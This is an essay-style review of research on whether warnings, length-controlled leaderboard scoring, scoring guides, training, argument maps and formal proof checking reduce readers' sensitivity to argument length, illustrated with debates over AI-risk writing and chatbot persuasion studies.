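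Karnofsky thought that the more harmful an action is, the more robust the case for it needs to be. Critics of the book can use this to argue against a worldwide halt, which would be harmful if the danger turned out to be small. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that building a superhuman AI is the more dangerous action, so the companies building it are the ones that need a robust case.

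## What makes readers less sensitive to length?

Nobody has yet shown that any technique makes people less sensitive to length. The best-tested remedy is to warn people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them. This roughly halves the chatbot's persuasive effect, but the experiments measured persuasion in general and didn't isolate the effect of length. People who rank AI models correct for length with a statistical method, but it needs many comparisons and can't help a reader judge a single report. The evidence for scoring guides and training is weaker. There seems to be no direct test of whether mapping an argument or giving each premise a probability reduces the effect of length.

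### Warning people about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Each person gave an opinion on a political subject, discussed it with a language model that tried to change their mind, and gave their opinion again. A randomly chosen group first read a warning that developers and users can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively.

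In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the change in their views by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, though the confidence interval just reaches zero. Adding which side the model would argue for to the warning made no further measurable difference.

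Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (37% to 60%), or only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The percentage may be an underestimate because warnings can't prevent all of the change. People with strong opinions tend to give a milder answer the second time they are asked, and this looks like persuasion when the model argues against their starting opinion, as it usually did. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

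*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a similar effect among 1,500 adults in the UK. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies using facts and evidence, the most persuasive approach in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards its position, and those who saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated moved 13.1. A third group, which also saw the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions, moved only 6.3 points.

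The label probably failed because people already knew that they had talked to an AI. At least 98% of each group knew this, including the group without a label. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't require a statement about the chatbot's aim like the one in the fuller notice. That notice may not work as well in practice, because people could get used to it and a dishonest campaign could lie in it. The notice also quoted an instruction to hide the chatbot's goal, which may have put people off by itself.

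Neither experiment varied length. The chatbot in the UK experiment behaved the same way in all three groups, so knowing its aim made people respond less to the same kind of fact-heavy text. They may have stopped being impressed by the number of facts, or they may have trusted everything it said less. Suppose a long text moves unwarned readers by 12 points and a short one by 8. If a warning lowers these figures to 6 and 4, readers are harder to persuade but still respond to length in the same proportion. If it lowers both to 5, the effect of length disappears. An experiment would have to vary both the warning and the length to distinguish these possibilities.

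### Do warnings make people doubt true claims too?

Warnings might also make people less persuaded by arguments for true claims, but neither experiment measured this. Both used political questions that mostly have reasonable arguments on each side, and Orchinik and Rand left the effect on factual beliefs to future research. Suppose a chatbot raises people's belief in whatever it argues for by 10 points, and a warning halves that effect. People then gain 5 points less confidence in true and false claims alike. If four in five of the chatbot's arguments support something true, the warning does more harm than good.

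A more encouraging finding comes from a follow-up to the experiments in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs. According to the magazine Nautilus, the AI was just as effective when researchers told participants that it would try to change their minds and asked them to try to convince it in return. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 955 people, found that such conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human.

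Warnings may make people discount a one-sided selection of facts more than the facts themselves. Selection matters a great deal on a policy question, where each side has good facts to choose from. It matters less when someone believes the moon landing was a hoax because the flag appeared to wave, since the explanation of the flag's movement is correct whatever the speaker's motive. If warnings do work this way, their effect is roughly what we would want. But the experiments used different instructions and topics, and nobody has randomly assigned the same warning to people discussing both kinds of topic.

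Warnings may also have less effect on readers of books and reports on AI risk than on chatbot users. The notice in the UK experiment revealed an aim that people might not have guessed. Anyone who picks up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already knows what its authors want them to believe.

### Subtracting the effect of length

People who rank language models correct for length more directly, by estimating how much it affects the judges and removing that effect from the scores.

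*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) controls for length in a test where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge favored longer answers, which made the test easy to exploit. The baseline model beat its own standard answers 64% of the time when the researchers asked it for as much detail as possible, but only 23% of the time when they asked it to be concise.

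Their correction starts by fitting this formula to the judge's choices:

probability of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction), where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The first term reflects how good the model is compared with the baseline, the second how much longer its answer is, and the third how difficult the instruction is. The length term levels off, so the second thousand extra words affect it less than the first thousand. The researchers then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

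For example, suppose the model term is 0.08, the length term is 0.50 and the instruction term is zero. The judge prefers the model's answer with probability logistic(0.58), or 64%. Without the length term, the probability falls to logistic(0.08), or 52%, so most of the model's apparent lead came from writing more.

In the real test, the correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 23–64% to 42–52%. The rankings' correlation with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing anonymous answers, also rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.98. But a developer could now cheat by cutting off a model's answers to questions it handled badly, because the formula would attribute the losses to the answers' short length. Dubois and colleagues therefore limited how much the length term could explain.

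Chatbot Arena's operators applied a similar correction to human votes, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. They measured the difference in length as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

The analysis divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, which gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. It also included headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. After correcting for length and formatting, a small model called Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

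Such corrections are now common. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a public ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compares training methods using the length correction built into *Arena-Hard*, a test with AI judges. In *RSI Arena* (2026), controlling for style shrank the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 rating points to 208. But one correction doesn't suit every task. Arena, the site that grew out of Chatbot Arena, went back to uncorrected scores for search in August 2025 because style affected people's votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

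It is unclear whether the corrected rankings are better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that corrects for style by default. On the live site in July 2026, the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and one Mistral model from 2nd to 28th. The researchers also compared their own rankings with a broad index of capabilities covering 38 of the models. The correlation was 0.72 without any correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after also correcting for length and language. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be due to chance, but neither correction brought the rankings closer to the index.

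This is probably because better models sometimes write longer or better-organised answers, so removing the effect of style also removes some information about quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. They also point out that separating bias from quality would require an experiment that varied the presentation but kept the content the same.

This problem is worse for arguments about AI risk. A researcher could ask thousands of people to compare many such arguments and estimate how persuasive each would be at equal length. That would show which arguments people find convincing but not which are right, whereas model rankings can at least be compared with tests that have correct answers. Someone with a single 186-page report also has no set of comparisons to fit a formula to. If they simply marked the report down for its length, they would discount its evidence along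 with its padding.

### Scoring guides and training

Human judges could instead score a text against a list of criteria, which should leave less room for a general impression of thoroughness to sway them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers evaluate AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client memo. The researchers had prompted the model to write at three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the answer intended to be better 67% of the time when they compared two answers, but their scores matched the intended order only 54% of the time when they used a scoring guide.

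This is weaker evidence against scoring guides than it looks, because the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the direct comparisons. A lawyer who always picked the longer text would have been right almost every time. To test the effect of length, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

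Yang and colleagues assume that an answer's advantage has two parts, *L* for length and *Q* for everything else, and that the rewriting reversed only *L*. Then

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3 and 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7,

so *L* is 13.3 percentage points and *Q* is 7.0. With equal lengths, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54% for scoring guides, although the two figures come from different sets of answers. So the guides may have done worse partly because they were less sensitive to length. Nobody knows, because the researchers did not repeat the scoring with the rewritten answers. The longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case *L* isn't all bias.

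Training may also make readers less sensitive to length, but its effect is just as uncertain. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) found that professional markers gave longer English essays higher scores, even after accounting for other measures of the students' English. The researchers then gave 84 trainee teachers short, medium and long essays that the professionals had scored equally. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.1 out of 5 and the long ones 2.7. Most of the difference came from poor essays.

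The trainees may have been biased against length, or the professionals may have been biased towards it and given long essays the same scores as better short ones. Fleckenstein and colleagues favour the first explanation, but they have no independent measure of quality to rule out the second. They also cite two earlier studies in which experienced markers' scores followed length slightly more closely than beginners' did.

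### Reading in a more structured way

Other techniques are plausible but have not been tested directly on length. One is the argument map, a diagram that connects a conclusion to the reasons for and against it. In a good map, a point that an author makes five times gets one box, so repetition no longer makes the case look stronger. A map of Carlsmith's 40,000-word argument would have six main boxes. But an author can also pad a map with minor points, as in the yards-long safety diagrams that worried Haddon-Cave.

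Giving each premise a probability can help readers notice when their overall estimate is higher than their reasons support. Suppose someone accepts all of Carlsmith's original probabilities, which give a 5% chance of catastrophe. They then read the full report, and its evidence persuades them to raise the third premise from 40% to 60%. The product rises to 7.7%. If they now feel that the chance is 20%, something other than the change to that premise has raised their estimate. It might be the report's length or a route to catastrophe that the six premises leave out. If it is a missing route, they should add it and estimate its probability. This method still risks the multiple-stage fallacy.

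Readers can also identify the premise that would change their mind and start with the pages about it. Someone who doubts that AI systems will seek power has little reason to read 50 pages on how fast computers are improving. The closest evidence comes from Rosenberg and colleagues' project, where even the best questions the two sides could find would have closed only about 5% of the gap between them. But knowing which premise matters could still keep a reader from being impressed by pages that don't bear on it.

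Equal word limits stop one side from winning by writing more. Carro and colleagues used them in debates that improved people's accuracy, but did not compare them with unequal limits, so the improvement may have come from hearing both sides. Palod and colleagues' paired arguments also had equal limits, so their results are ambiguous in the same way. Equal limits can also be unfair, since it often takes longer to explain what is wrong with a claim than to make it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with debaters, limiting an AI to short replies removed about two thirds of its factual claims. A fairer rule might limit each side's summary and let readers look up the evidence for any point they doubt.

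### When a computer checks every step

Length matters least when nobody has to judge the reasoning by reading it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) says the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take a person more than six months, but the two communities certified it correct the next day, after several independent checks.

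A version of 76,000 lines appeared a few days later. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks that confirmed both versions. The first proof is more than 200 times as long as the second, but that is no reason to trust it more or less. People still have to make sure that the checking program works and that the statement it verified is the Riemann hypothesis, and neither job gets harder as the proof gets longer.

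A computer could check part of an argument about AI risk in the same way, confirming in a few lines that Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. But most of his report is there to support those probabilities, which depend on how future AI systems will behave and what people will do with them, and do not follow from agreed axioms. A proof checker would also accept a valid argument with false premises, such as one concluding that every toaster can travel through time.

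Writing an argument in a formal language such as Lean could still expose some mistakes. Müller and Cannon claim that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In Lean, its author would have to define the word once, or use two different words and prove that they are connected. Readers would then know exactly which premises to judge, but they would need evidence to judge them, and some of that evidence doesn't exist yet.
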